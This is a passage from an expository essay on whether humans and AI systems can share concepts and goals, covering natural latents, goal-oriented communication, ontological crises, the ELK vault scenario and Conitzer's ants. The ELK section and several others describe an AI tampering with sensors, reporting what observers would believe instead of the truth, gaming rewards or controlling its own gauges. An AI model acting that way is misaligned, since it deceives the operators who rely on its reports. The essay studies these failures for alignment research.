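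The test is also much easier to apply to some machines than to others. A language model was trained on many stories about people who look for things in the wrong place, so it may pass by imitation. The monitoring AI has only vibrations and short commands. It could try to warn the operators and adjust its messages according to whether they seem to have understood, yet still fail every question about Sally because it has no data about candy. A fair test would have to use situations covered by its data, such as a faulty gauge misleading the operators about turbine 3. Researchers could then see whether the AI changed its message to correct the operators' mistake.

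## Mathematical results on translation between agents

Quine's linguist could not choose between "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" because both translations fitted everything he saw. Two mathematical theories address this difficulty. The theory of natural latents concerns which concepts two agents must share, however differently they think. The theory of goal-oriented communication is about when two agents can achieve a goal without working out what the other means.

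### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two agents, Alice and Bob, each with a statistical model of the same environment. The models make identical predictions but use different *latent variables*, which are unobserved quantities that explain the observations. Alice wants a guarantee that anyone who knew the value of Bob's latent, Λᴮ, could work out the value of hers, Λᴬ. Bob's model would then contain what he needs to express her concept, whatever else was in it.

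The set-up divides the observations into two parts, X₁ and X₂, such as events in two places or at two times. It makes two assumptions about the agents. They agree on how likely every combination of X₁ and X₂ is, and each agent's latent satisfies a condition called *mediation*:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Once you know Λ, seeing X₁ doesn't help you predict X₂. With a loaded die, early rolls help you predict later ones because they reveal the loading. If you already knew the loading exactly, the early rolls wouldn't help, so the loading mediates between early and late rolls.

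Another condition, *redundancy*, requires that either part of the data alone is enough to determine the latent. For some functions f₁ and f₂,

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

In a photograph of a red bicycle, you can tell the bicycle's colour from almost any small patch of the frame. A latent that satisfies both conditions is a *natural latent*. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas that has settled in its container. You can measure the temperature at either end, and once you know it, learning the exact motions of the molecules at one end gives you no information about those at the other.

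Their main theorem is that if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent of Bob's that satisfies mediation.

In the gas example, suppose Alice's latent is whether the gas is hot or cold, and some value of Bob's latent leaves both possible. By mediation, the two ends of the container are independent given that value, so there is some chance that the left end moves like hot gas while the right end moves like cold gas. But this can't happen, because by redundancy either end alone determines the temperature of the whole gas. Bob's latent must therefore determine whether the gas is hot or cold.

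Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob may use any latent that satisfies mediation, and X₁ itself does, because once he knows X₁, he can learn nothing more about it from X₂. The guarantee then requires Alice's latent to be a function of X₁. Bob could equally have chosen X₂, so her latent must also be a function of X₂. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

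If Alice is a person and Bob is an AI, her natural concepts are guaranteed to be recoverable from his latents, but he may draw any number of further distinctions she cannot express. Alice can be sure of expressing one of Bob's concepts only if that concept is natural. When both latents are natural, each determines the other, so the two agents have the same concept under different names.

Real data rarely satisfy either condition exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell prove a version with errors. They measure these in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a single toss of a fair coin. Let ε_red be the uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains for someone who has seen only one part of the data. Let ε_med be the information that X₁ still gives about X₂ once Bob's latent is known. Then the uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains for someone who knows Bob's is at most

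ε_med + 2 × ε_red

Small failures of the conditions therefore cause only small failures of translation.

The theorem guarantees that Bob's latents contain Alice's natural concept, but not that Bob uses it. Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that he probably would. A natural latent is the least information a mind can keep from one part of the data and still predict the other, so a mind with limited capacity has a reason to keep exactly that. It is also the most information a mind can recover when either part of its input may be missing. Minsky also expected limited minds to converge on simple ideas, but he did not define which ideas those would be.

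### A coin with an unknown bias

Suppose a coin's bias, its probability of coming up heads, is unknown and initially equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. X₁ and X₂ are separate batches of 1,000 flips each. Mediation holds exactly because someone who knows the bias learns nothing about one batch from the other.

Redundancy holds only approximately, because a batch of flips gives only an estimate of the bias. The standard error, which is roughly the typical gap between the estimate and the true bias, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for bias p and n flips. With 1,000 flips and p near 0.5, it is about 0.016, so two people who had seen different batches of that size would usually agree to within a few hundredths.

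Suppose Alice thinks about a coin in terms of its bias. Bob might think in terms of odds, so that her 0.6 is his "3 to 2". Or he might have no notion of chance and just keep a list of the first 1,000 results. That list is an unusual latent, but it satisfies mediation, and Bob can still estimate Alice's bias from it by dividing the number of heads by 1,000. Alice, however, could not reconstruct his list from the bias.

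With only 10 flips per batch, the standard error rises to about 0.16, so a fair coin can easily give seven heads in one batch and four in the other. Neither agent can then tell from its batch whether the coin is slightly biased towards heads. Although both agents reason perfectly about the same coin, they can share little more than the coarse concepts "nearly always heads", "nearly always tails" and "somewhere in between".

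Wentworth and Lorell quantify a simpler question, whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch. Someone who has seen only the second batch of 1,000 flips can nearly always answer correctly. The remaining uncertainty averages 0.058 bits, most of it from coins that are almost fair. The theorem then implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the answer. For batches of nine flips (an odd number rules out ties), the average uncertainty is about 0.55 bits, and the limit rises to about 1.1 bits. The answer contains only one bit, so the limit is uninformative for batches of that size.

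The result also depends on how the agents divide the data. If X₁ and X₂ were single flips, neither would reveal much about the bias, so the bias would fail the redundancy condition badly. For 1,000 rolls of a die, Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating the first 500 and the last 500 as the two parts, because their error bound gets worse as the number of parts grows. They assume that Alice and Bob can agree on the division, which is a substantial assumption for two minds with different memories and attention spans.

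An exact natural latent exists only when two parts of the data obey a strict common constraint and are otherwise independent, so some data have none. For example, if morning cloud and afternoon rain matched on nine days out of ten, they would not be independent, but nothing of interest could be worked out with certainty from either one alone. Much human knowledge looks more like this example than like the temperature of a gas.

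The theorem shows that a translation exists wherever a natural latent exists, but it gives no method for finding the translation. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents still have to work out which word refers to which latent. The search might be hopeless in practice. For example, if Bob stored the temperature in encrypted form, it would still mathematically be a function of his latent, but Alice could not read it without the key.

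Checking a proposed translation also takes work. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) defines a model as interpretable to a user if translating the model's answer into the user's terms gives the same result as translating the input and having the user reason about it. To be certain that the two results always match, one would have to try every input, and a picture of only 100 black or white dots has 2¹⁰⁰ versions, about a million trillion trillion. The paper proves that the check becomes manageable if a small set of concepts carries everything in the input that matters for the task, and if the translation of each concept is sound. With ten yes-or-no concepts, there would be 1,024 cases to check. A small shared vocabulary would therefore make a translation much easier to test, but someone would have to find that vocabulary first.

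### When the agents observe different things

The theorem requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions about the same observations. Wentworth and Lorell relax this slightly by allowing each agent to have further observations that the other lacks, as long as both observe X₁ and X₂. A person and a radar system may not share even those observations, since the person receives patterns of light and the radar receives echoes. Describing both as observing "the distance to the wall" would assume a shared concept in order to prove that they share concepts.

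In *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, Hu (2025) concludes that the less experience two agents share, the longer a message must be to convey a concept between them. Someone who has never seen an avocado can learn the concept from a few examples or a short description. An English speaker and a Chinese speaker can match their words for "horse" with one line in a dictionary. But explaining "horse" to people who live where there are no horses takes a long account of anatomy, behaviour and differences from other animals. Hu compares such a message to a seed, which the listener grows into the full concept using their own experience.

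In an extreme case, the person sees only X₁ and the machine sees only X₂. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem does not cover this case, because neither agent has a model of both parts. The analysis here extends their definitions and is not a published result.

A person might watch a yard through a camera while a machine watches it by radar. The camera shows each object's position and colour, while the radar shows its position and whether it is metal. If position, colour and material are unrelated to one another, then position is a natural latent between the two kinds of data, because each party can work it out from its own data and it accounts for all the correlation between them.

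Position is also all that the person and the machine have in common, so any concept that both could apply using only their own data would have to be a function of position. Once the person knows where an object is, the camera image contains no more information about whether it is metal, so they could not check the machine's use of "metal" by reasoning from the image. They could still rely on the machine's reports, as the power station's operators did with G.

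Nothing in the camera image marks position as the shared part, since colour is just as vivid to the person. To find out what they share, the person and the machine need to match observations made at the same moments. For example, the person could signal whenever an object crosses the gate, and the machine could look for what changes in its own data at those times. Without at least a little shared observation of this kind, the two could have the same concept and never discover it.

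If colour and material are related, for example because brown objects are often rusty iron, then position no longer accounts for everything that links the two views. The remaining link is only a tendency, so there is no longer an exact natural latent. The two parties could still exchange useful guesses about that link.

The power station is an example. The AI senses vibrations and the operators see breakdowns. A week's breakdown records cannot determine the value of G, so G is not natural between the two kinds of data. The AI and the operators could share at most something coarser, such as "likely to fail soon".

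Engineers can give people access to the machine's data by building a display that turns vibrations or echoes into pictures. But the theorem requires both agents to make the same predictions, and seeing the same data does not ensure that. An AI that notices patterns across ten thousand frequencies will predict breakdowns that the operators do not expect. Wentworth and Lorell's error bounds allow for imperfect mediation and redundancy, but not for differing predictions.

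The same problem affects Cappelen and Dever's story of a factor that links hospital patients, migratory birds and the weather. The factor could well be natural, because someone might be able to infer it from the hospital records alone or from the bird records alone. But the people in the story regard patients and birds as unrelated, so their model does not explain the link and their latents need not contain the factor. The theorem guarantees translation between agents who already understand the same phenomenon equally well, but an AI is most useful, and translation is most needed, where the AI understands something that people don't.

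### Communicating without a common language

Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication concerns how to send data intact over a noisy channel, and assumes that sender and receiver have agreed on a code. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication* (Goldreich, Juba and Sudan, 2011) studies the complementary problem, in which every signal arrives intact but the parties have no agreed language.

Their model has a *user*, who wants something, and a *server*, who may be able to help. Everything else is the *world*. Each of the three is a rule that takes its current state and the messages it has just received, and produces a new state and new messages. A goal combines a description of how the world can behave with a *referee*, a function that maps the world's history to 1 for success or 0 for failure. Success depends on the world's history rather than the conversation because the same words could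 be right with one server and wrong with another. For a task that the user repeats indefinitely, the goal is achieved if only finitely many attempts fail.

The main example of a server is a printer. The world gives the user a document, and the referee checks whether the right page comes out. A server is *helpful* if at least one user strategy reaches the goal whatever state the server starts in. The difficulty is that the user doesn't know which strategy that is.

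A helpful partner is not enough for reliable communication if the user gets no feedback. In one example, two printers each receive a 0 or a 1. The first prints what it receives, and the second prints the opposite. Each is perfectly helpful to a user who knows which printer it is, but no single strategy works with both if the user never learns what was printed. If the environment sends the user one bit indicating whether the last page was correct, the user can assume the printer is the first kind and switch after the first mistake.

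That extra bit makes possible what Goldreich and colleagues call *sensing*, a yes-or-no signal that the user can compute from its own state and that indicates whether things are going well. Useful sensing must have two properties. *Safety* means that if the user is failing, the signal will eventually be "no". *Viability* means that with a suitable strategy and server, the signal settles on "yes". Each is easy to achieve alone, since a signal that is always "no" is safe and one that is always "yes" is viable, but neither signal is useful.

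Juba's *Compatibility among Diversity* illustrates this with a user who directs a warehouse robot over a network. If a shelf blocks the user's view of the delivery point, the signal may stay at "no" even though the package has arrived. This doesn't make the sensing unsafe, but the sensing is viable only if the user has some way to get a "yes" when the job is done, for instance by clearing the line of sight or having another robot confirm the delivery.

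With safe and viable sensing, the user can follow a *universal strategy* that works with every helpful server in the class:

1. List every possible strategy. Each one is a computer program, so the list can be in order of length. In effect, each is a guess about what the server's messages mean and how to reply.
2. Follow the first strategy on the list, ignoring the signal for a short period in case earlier mistakes are still causing trouble.
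3. If the signal is "no" after that, move on to the next strategy.

The proof follows the same steps. Because the server is helpful, a suitable strategy is somewhere on the list. Because sensing is safe, the user never gets stuck for good on a failing strategy before reaching it. Because sensing is viable, the user never abandons the suitable strategy once it gets there. (If the signal itself is sometimes wrong, the user has to go back to earlier strategies from time to time, and the argument still works.)

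None of this depends on how either party perceives the world. The server could sense by radar, by smell or in some way nobody has thought of. But the theory makes the strong demand that a helpful server allow success from any starting state, so no mistake can be permanent. A printer meets this condition because a garbled page only wastes paper. A power station might not, because one misinterpreted command could destroy a turbine.

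### The cost of trying every interpretation

If the server ignores every message that doesn't begin with a particular k-bit password, it is perfectly helpful to anyone who knows the password, but a user who doesn't may need up to 2ᵏ attempts to find it. For k = 20 that is 1,048,576 attempts, and each additional bit doubles the number.

For any strategy, there is some password on which the user makes at least 2ᵏ⁻² errors, or 262,144 for k = 20, if each failed round counts as an error. To show this, Goldreich and colleagues imagine choosing the password at random. In the first 2ᵏ⁻¹ rounds, a user can try at most half of the 2ᵏ possible passwords, so there is at least an even chance that all of those rounds fail. The average number of errors is therefore at least 2ᵏ⁻², and at least one password must lead to that many.

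The universal strategy takes even longer when feedback is slow. If the station's operators had to wait a week to learn whether each interpretation was wrong, testing a million would take about 20,000 years. Goldreich and colleagues do not recommend using the strategy. They offer it as proof that the problem can be solved, and as a reason to look for special cases with faster solutions.

The simplest improvement is to put the most likely interpretations at the top of the list. Juba describes a more systematic version, in which the server's designers had a typical population of users in mind. If our user can guess roughly what that population was like, it can try the population's typical strategies and succeed about as quickly as a member would. An AI trained on human writing is close to this case, but one trained only on radio signals has no such population of human users unless its makers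 deliberately supply one.

Better feedback can help even more. Suppose the lock showed how many of the 20 bits in each guess were correct. The user could then change one bit at a time, keep each change that raised the count, and open the lock within 21 attempts. Juba expects that real situations will often provide this kind of feedback, such as "off by x", whereas the basic theory has only right or wrong. Ordinary language learning has the same advantage, since a traveller who gets most of a sentence right usually gets some response that helps with the rest.

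How long it would take to learn to communicate with an unfamiliar AI depends on whether people can work out its concepts step by step. If the concepts build on one another and people can test them separately, each success shortens the remaining search. If nothing makes sense until everything does, as with a password, sensing still guarantees success, but only after longer than anyone could wait.

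### Reaching a goal without sharing meanings

Sudan, Goldreich and Juba (2009), in *Universal Semantic Communication*, consider a sender who wants to transmit an algorithm to a receiver, Bob, without knowing his programming language. They argue that for any Bob, there could be two senders who use different languages and mean different algorithms, but whose messages look identical to him. He therefore cannot know which algorithm he has received. They say he doesn't need to know, because two algorithms he can't tell apart are equally useful to him. In their summary, communication resolves the misunderstanding "functionally" but not "formally".

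That answer is satisfying for a printer, where the page is all anyone wants, but less so when two interpretations that have agreed so far could diverge in new circumstances. Safe sensing would detect the resulting failure only after it had happened.

Goldreich and colleagues also defend the stronger position that the meaning of a communication is the end it achieves. They trace this view to John Dewey and Bronisław Malinowski in the 1920s, and compare their model to Wittgenstein's "language games", such as the one in which a builder calls "slab!" and his assistant brings a slab. On this view, a user who reliably gets the right page has understood the printer as well as anyone could. Juba is more cautious, granting that linguists would call this the study of pragmatics (the use and effects of language). Citing Quine, he says that learning the other party's whole code would be too hard.

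Of the five levels of communication, the theory is best suited to communicating what to do. It also covers facts when the user's goal is to obtain one and the user can check it. It doesn't require the user to learn the server's reasons or goals. The referee in this case represents the operators' goal, so the operators' sensing could correctly indicate success for years while the monitoring AI was only trying to keep G low.

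Goldreich and colleagues outline a symmetric model in which each party has its own goal, and communication succeeds only if all the goals are met. *Universal Semantic Communication II* (Juba and Sudan, 2009) states the general thesis that communication without a common language is feasible "provided the goals of the communicating players are verifiable and compatible". The theory assumes compatible goals and gives conditions under which the parties can cooperate, but it leaves open how strangers could find out whether their goals are compatible.

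Goldreich and colleagues prove that, for a sufficiently varied class of servers, users cannot relax their checks even if they know the other party is helpful. For any hostile server that can fool a user's sensing, one can build a hybrid that behaves like the hostile server when messages are short and like a good one when they begin with enough padding. The hybrid counts as helpful because a user who pads every message will succeed with it, but a user who sends short messages meets the hostile behaviour. Sensing that is reliably safe with every helpful server must therefore be safe with hostile ones too. The result depends on a weak definition of "helpful", which requires only that some user can succeed with the server.

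### When a person cannot check progress

Juba reports that, for tasks with a definite end, a user has a strategy that works with every server in a given class if and only if some sensing exists that is safe for the class and viable with each server in it. The need for sensing is less surprising than it sounds, because a strategy that stops only when the task is done signals success by stopping. Combined with the hybrid argument, the result implies that a person who wants to be able to deal with any helpful stranger needs a check that even a deceiver could not pass.

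Repeated tasks in which wrong messages do no harm are an exception. Goldreich and colleagues show that a user can manage such tasks without any feedback. For example, someone who broadcasts the same distress call in every known language will succeed if one listener understands, and need never learn which language worked. The same method would be dangerous for commands to a power station, because sending every possible version of a command would include the harmful ones.

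An agent can sometimes check a task that it cannot do. Juba describes a user with a small memory who hands a long calculation to a powerful computer. The user asks for the full record of the calculation and tests whether randomly chosen steps follow from the ones before them. With enough tests, the user can be confident in an answer it could not have worked out itself. The check protects the user equally against mistakes, lies and misunderstandings.

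Sudan and colleagues showed that such checks have a limit for a user with modest computing power. The user can get the answer to a problem from any suitable helper, without a common language, if a computer could solve the problem with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it took an enormous amount of time. (These problems form the class PSPACE.) For harder problems, no strategy works with every suitable helper, even if the helpers have unlimited computing power. In the proof, a helper chooses its replies to end the conversation as soon as possible. A computer with a reasonable amount of memory could simulate that whole conversation, so such a computer could find any answer the user gets from the helper. Even a helper who knew every answer would be unable to convey some of them to a stranger, solely because of misunderstanding.

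People are in an even weaker position when the outcome is far off or the machine controls the evidence. If an AI recommends a change to the turbines whose benefits are expected in thirty years, the operators get no useful signal before then. If the AI also runs the gauges, the signal may be "yes" only because the gauges are wrong, so the sensing is not safe. The operators could still follow the AI's advice, which could be excellent, but this theory would not assure them that they had understood it. An independent gauge, or a short-term effect that the AI predicts and people can measure, would restore part of the check.

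The operators might also want to find out what the AI is trying to achieve. In the theory, this is a goal like any other, so it needs its own sensing, meaning some observation that would differ depending on whether their account of the AI's aim was right. Years of smooth running would not provide it, because the turbines would have run just as smoothly under several different aims.

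## Thought experiments about translating goals

The operators need to work out what the monitoring AI is trying to achieve, and they also need to give it one of their own goals, such as running the turbines safely. To pursue that goal, the AI needs some counterpart of "safely" in its own ontology. If its concept of safety differed from the operators' in one case out of a million, its safety reports would hardly ever mislead anyone.

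Goals need a closer match than reports do because two concepts that agree in every familiar case may differ in an unforeseen one, as with Asimov's law about injury. An agent with a goal looks for the plan that scores highest, so it doesn't come across such cases at random. Suppose the AI compares a million plans, and its concept of safety is wrong about just one, which strains the turbines in a way the concept leaves out. If that plan also generates the most electricity, the AI will probably pick it.

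The arguments about such failures rely mostly on thought experiments, which can show how a translation might go wrong but not how often.

### A goal whose terms disappear

Even a single agent can face this problem if it changes its view of what the world is made of. De Blanc calls the result an ontological crisis. He imagines an agent that knows classical physics and is programmed to keep a region at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the motion of atoms. Its programmers then replace the classical model with a quantum one, in which atoms are not basic objects and may not appear at all. The agent now has a better model of the world but can't tell which states of the world are good.

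One way to avoid translating a goal is to define it in terms of the agent's own inputs, which stay the same when the agent's model of the world changes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, does this by maximising a reward signal it receives. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the builders care about the world, the signal is only a stand-in for it, and the agent may find ways to manipulate the signal.

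His own proposal keeps the old goal and builds a map, φ, from the new model to the old one. To value a state s of the new model, the agent finds the old state o that corresponds to it and uses the old value. If the correspondence is uncertain, the agent takes an average, weighted by probability:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(o | s) × U_old(o), summed over all old states o

De Blanc applies this to an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor is a row of four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns there are five squares.

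A good map should let either model stand in for the other. Take any state in the new model, translate it into the old one, let the old model predict the effect of a move, and translate the answer back with a second map. The result should match what the new model predicts directly. After translation, the two models should also agree about what the agent will see. De Blanc adds up the mismatches and has a program adjust both maps little by little to shrink the total. The best of ten runs gave this map:

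| New square | Corresponding old square | Value for the goal "right end" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

The agent therefore goes to the new right end, which is what most people would expect of it.

The fit is poor in the middle because five squares can't be matched one-to-one with four. In the new model, an agent that moves right from square 3 always arrives on square 4. With de Blanc's numbers, predicting the same move by way of the old model gives that outcome a probability of only about 36%, and puts the agent at the far end about half the time. The poor fit also affects goals that concern the middle of the corridor. If the agent had wanted to stand on the second square from the left, the same map would have valued new square 2 at 1 and new square 3 at about 0.5. The 0.5 is a by-product of making the two models'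 predictions agree, not a judgment that the third square is half as good, and it would be the same whatever reason the programmers had for choosing the second square.

De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. He leaves open what to do when an agent's sensors or motors change, and how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes. He also grants that the goal could, at a stretch, mean stopping one step short of the right end, since the corridor is longer than the agent thought. His method chooses between these readings using only the structure of the two models, whereas a person would ask why anyone wanted the agent in the corridor.

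The map also depends on both models of the corridor having the same two moves and three possible sights, but a person and a radar system may have no moves or sights in common.

### Concepts finer than ours

The fifth square was at least the same sort of thing as the other four, but a more capable mind might discover that the world varies in a way the goal doesn't cover. Before aeroplanes, a landowner's right to keep people off a plot hardly needed a height limit. Once people could fly, someone had to decide whether crossing the plot at a thousand metres was trespass. Courts and legislatures eventually limited the right to a certain height, but they could not have worked out that height from the boundary lines on the map.

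The same thing can happen to any concept. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors treats a concept as a region in a space whose dimensions are qualities such as hue, brightness and weight. If a mind adds a dimension to that space, the old boundary doesn't determine how far the region extends in the new direction. Something could then meet every condition people had thought of and still be unlike anything they wanted. For example, an AI told to stay inside a box might learn physics that lets it leave without breaking any rule about the walls.

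Adults are sometimes in the AI's position. Experiments in the tradition of the psychologist Jean Piaget suggest that small children don't distinguish the volume of a liquid from its height in the glass. Suppose a four-year-old asks for the most juice, and the choice is between a tall, narrow glass and a wide one that holds more. The adult has both concepts and knows how the child is thinking, but that doesn't settle whether to hand over the tall glass, which will please the child now, or the wide one, which the child would probably choose in a few years. The adult can predict that later choice because other children have grown up and learned the difference. If no person had ever acquired an AI's finer concepts, the AI would have no similar evidence about what people would choose once they had them.

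### The vault and its two reporters

De Blanc could write down both of his models, but nobody can do that for a large neural network. An obvious alternative is to train the network to translate for us. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examine how this could fail. They wrote it at the Alignment Research Center, which works on making powerful AI act as its builders intend.

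"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an imaginary building, the SmartVault, whose sensors and machinery protect a diamond. People can watch the diamond through a camera, but the machinery is too complicated for them to operate, so an AI does it. The AI's core is a *predictor*, which uses the camera's recent pictures and a proposed series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the AI carries out the actions with the best predicted rating.

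Some sequences of actions would swap the diamond for a fake or feed the camera a false picture, and the video would still look perfect. But the predictor could not have predicted that video correctly without taking the tampering into account in some form. The information people need is therefore somewhere in its activations, even though it isn't in the video.

The trainers therefore add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on easy cases, where people are certain of the answer, and hope it will also answer honestly in hard ones. Two very different reporters would answer every training question correctly.

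The *direct translator* converts the predictor's concepts into human ones. For example, the predictor might track what is at each point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" or "out of the country". The translator finds the diamond's location and picks the description that fits.

The *human simulator* uses only the predicted video and the list of actions. It works out what a person who saw them would believe and gives that as its answer.

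| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody steals the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy thief takes it | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A skilled thief leaves a perfect fake | Diamond | No | Yes |

The reporters give different answers only in the case of the skilled thief. Adding such cases to the training data wouldn't help, because the people labelling them would see a diamond and write "yes". Every label records a human judgement, which is what the simulator reproduces. If the labellers sometimes make mistakes, training will even favour the simulator, because it makes the same mistakes.

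Christiano and colleagues then look for better labels. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and supply the correct answers afterwards. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits number 9, which the observer doesn't consider. A reporter that imitates this observer will get the answer wrong. A reporter that imitates a person thorough enough to check all 100 will get it right, but will still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows.

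AI assistants might help people learn that physics. This would extend the limit, but a gap could remain if finding useful patterns by training a network is easier than turning them into science. For instance, training a network to predict how proteins fold may take far fewer resources than training one that can also explain why they fold that way. At the extreme, people could adopt the AI's own model of the world and use it to label the cases. But the best model might not represent diamonds or robbers, in which case people could predict the video very well without knowing how to answer the question.

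Another approach is to keep the same labels and penalise the simulator for how it works. A penalty on complexity would favour the honest translator when the AI's ontology is close to ours, but the simulator when the two are far apart. This is because the simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, whose size is fixed, while the translator needs only a kind of dictionary, which gets longer as the AI's ontology moves away from ours, for example from solid objects to molecules, then atoms, then fields. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about penalising slow computation, because the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, but they could not rule out failure there either.

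A later proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge) describes how a reporter could earn this reward without giving any information about what had happened to the diamond. The reporter could use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the video.

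This argument doesn't show that a real system would learn the simulator. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe one coherent case where it fails, because they want methods that will still work on far more capable systems than exist today. They thought it plausible that training on easy questions would produce an honest reporter. They also suggest that people looking inside an unfamiliar model might recognise the right correspondence when they found it, because everything would "click into place". Researchers have since built tools that put internal states into words. The argument does show that both reporters could answer correctly in every case people can check. The vault's goal is ambiguous in the same way, because if "safe" in the AI's ontology might mean "looks safe to people", its builders have not yet managed to tell it to guard the diamond.

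### Wentworth and Yudkowsky on how alien an AI's concepts would be

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for arguing that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, has written that an AI "doesn't have thoughts built up from the same concepts you use". Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, guesses that this belief accounts for most of the difference between their views. Wentworth himself favours the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which holds that the structure of the world leads very different minds to much the same concepts. (His work on natural latents is an attempt to make this exact.)

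Wentworth gives Yudkowsky's side a probability of about 10–20%. If Yudkowsky is right, Wentworth considers 99% a reasonable estimate of the chance of disaster. An AI with the goal of keeping humans around would apply its own concept of "human", and it might replace us with something that took fewer resources to maintain and still satisfied the concept. Wentworth admits that he is simplifying. He expects that our concepts could be translated into such an AI's terms, but that the translation would be very long, so the AI's builders would need great precision to instil it.

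Yudkowsky gave a more detailed position in a reply under the post. He expects an AI's concepts to resemble ours where they serve only to predict the natural world, and wouldn't be surprised if it had distinct thoughts about electrons. He expects less resemblance in concepts about possible actions, and least in *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. For example, an AI for which nothing takes effort might have no concept of "easy to understand", and might instead sort problems by how well they yield to seven different methods. He considers human values heavily reflective. In support, one commenter points out that people care a great deal about their own emotions and about having some control over their future, whereas a robot that only wanted less blue in the universe would hardly need to refer to itself.

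If Yudkowsky is right about this, a shared understanding of physics would be poor evidence of a shared understanding of what matters. For example, the turbine AI might have a concept that exactly matches "crack" but no concept that matches "acceptable risk".

Several people objected that a capable AI would have to model human concepts to deal with humans at all. One argued that treating people as if they pursue goals is an efficient way to predict what they do, so an AI that predicts people well should contain human values as fairly explicit variables. It might even represent what people would value after more thought, as an adult can partly foresee what a young cousin will come to care about. The commenter added that these variables needn't be related to the AI's own values.

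In reply, Wentworth plays devil's advocate and imagines an AI that models the entire world as quantum fields. The model includes humans and everything they think. The AI can answer an exam question by simulating what each possible answer would cause the examiner to do and giving the one that earns the mark, without considering what the words mean. It could hold conversations in the same way. Nobody expects a real system to work like this, but the case shows that a mind could predict people perfectly without using any of their concepts to choose its own goals.

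A sceptical commenter asked why this would matter. If the AI can predict exactly which things people would call "the company", they could tell it to improve the company in a way they would accept after long deliberation. Wentworth answered that the AI would still pursue the instruction as translated into its own ontology, where "company" and "accept" might differ from our meanings in unusual conditions. Another participant thought the danger lay in cases where nobody is present to accept or refuse. While there is a real person to predict, that person's reaction keeps the AI's concept of acceptance close to ours. Without one, the AI must rely on its own idea of what someone would have said. For instance, an AI rewarded in training for matching a philosopher's spoken judgements might have learned to predict sound waves in one part of a room, which would no longer carry those judgements if the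 philosopher left.

The example helps explain why a good test score may not be conclusive, but it assumes an AI with an extreme ontology. An AI that learned from human writing would have strong reasons to use something closer to human concepts from the start. Another objection is that an AI with a completely incommensurable ontology could not read our books either. It would have to rebuild science by slow experiment, and it would be bad at manipulating us. If it understood enough to learn physics from us, it could probably learn what we value too. This makes a total mismatch look less dangerous, at least at first, but it offers little reassurance about a partial one, where an AI learns from our textbooks but keeps its own idea of an acceptable outcome.

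About eighteen months later, Wentworth returned to Yudkowsky's example. He agreed that an AI wouldn't use "easy to understand" in its own thinking as a person does, although the concept might still be a natural one for predicting people. They therefore disagreed less than the post suggested, since on both accounts an AI might accurately represent a human value as a fact about humans without being guided by it. Yudkowsky had also doubted that training could reliably point an AI at a chosen goal, even if a good translation existed, and Wentworth replied that he didn't expect ordinary training to do so either. Neither had experimental evidence about minds with other senses, so their probabilities are best read as informed guesses.

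### Options that no instruction covers

Conitzer argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that even if an AI understood every human concept exactly as people do and was willing to obey, our instructions might still not settle what it should do. A superintelligent AI would have options that no human could have thought of, and our concepts might fit them badly or not at all. He can't give a direct example, because any option he described would be one a human had thought of. So he imagines ants that have gained control over what humans do, and asks what the ants could tell them to do. The ants succeed if the humans do what the ants would want by the ants' own concepts.

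He explores the possibilities in seven short memoirs by humans who serve ants. In the first, the humans build bridges for the colony and spear anteaters, because ants can understand those tasks. When the ants begin to die in large numbers, the humans carry on with the same tasks because they have never studied disease.

Giving the humans more freedom creates other problems. If they get satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony, they may breed anteaters on enormous farms, release them next to the ants and then kill them. The ants could not have forbidden this, because they have no concept of a farm. If the humans may take only actions that ants would recognise, they can lead infected ants away from the colony but can't develop an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse. Another memoir protects the anthill as a sacred concept and leaves everything else open. The humans then fill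 the galaxy with laboratories working to keep Earth's ants safe, and no ant can ever live on another planet if that would mean altering the hill.

In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans do. It decides that some ants should travel at close to the speed of light so that they can watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that there is always a right answer, because an ant that understood relativity would no longer be much like an ant. The example of the four-year-old and the juice raises the same problem, but a child can grow up and say which glass they wanted, while the Council has no ant with human understanding to ask.

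Some human goals may have no equivalent in a better understanding of the world. In a footnote, Conitzer mentions people who care about what happens to ghosts. An AI that knew there were no ghosts could understand these people perfectly and still not know what to do for them.

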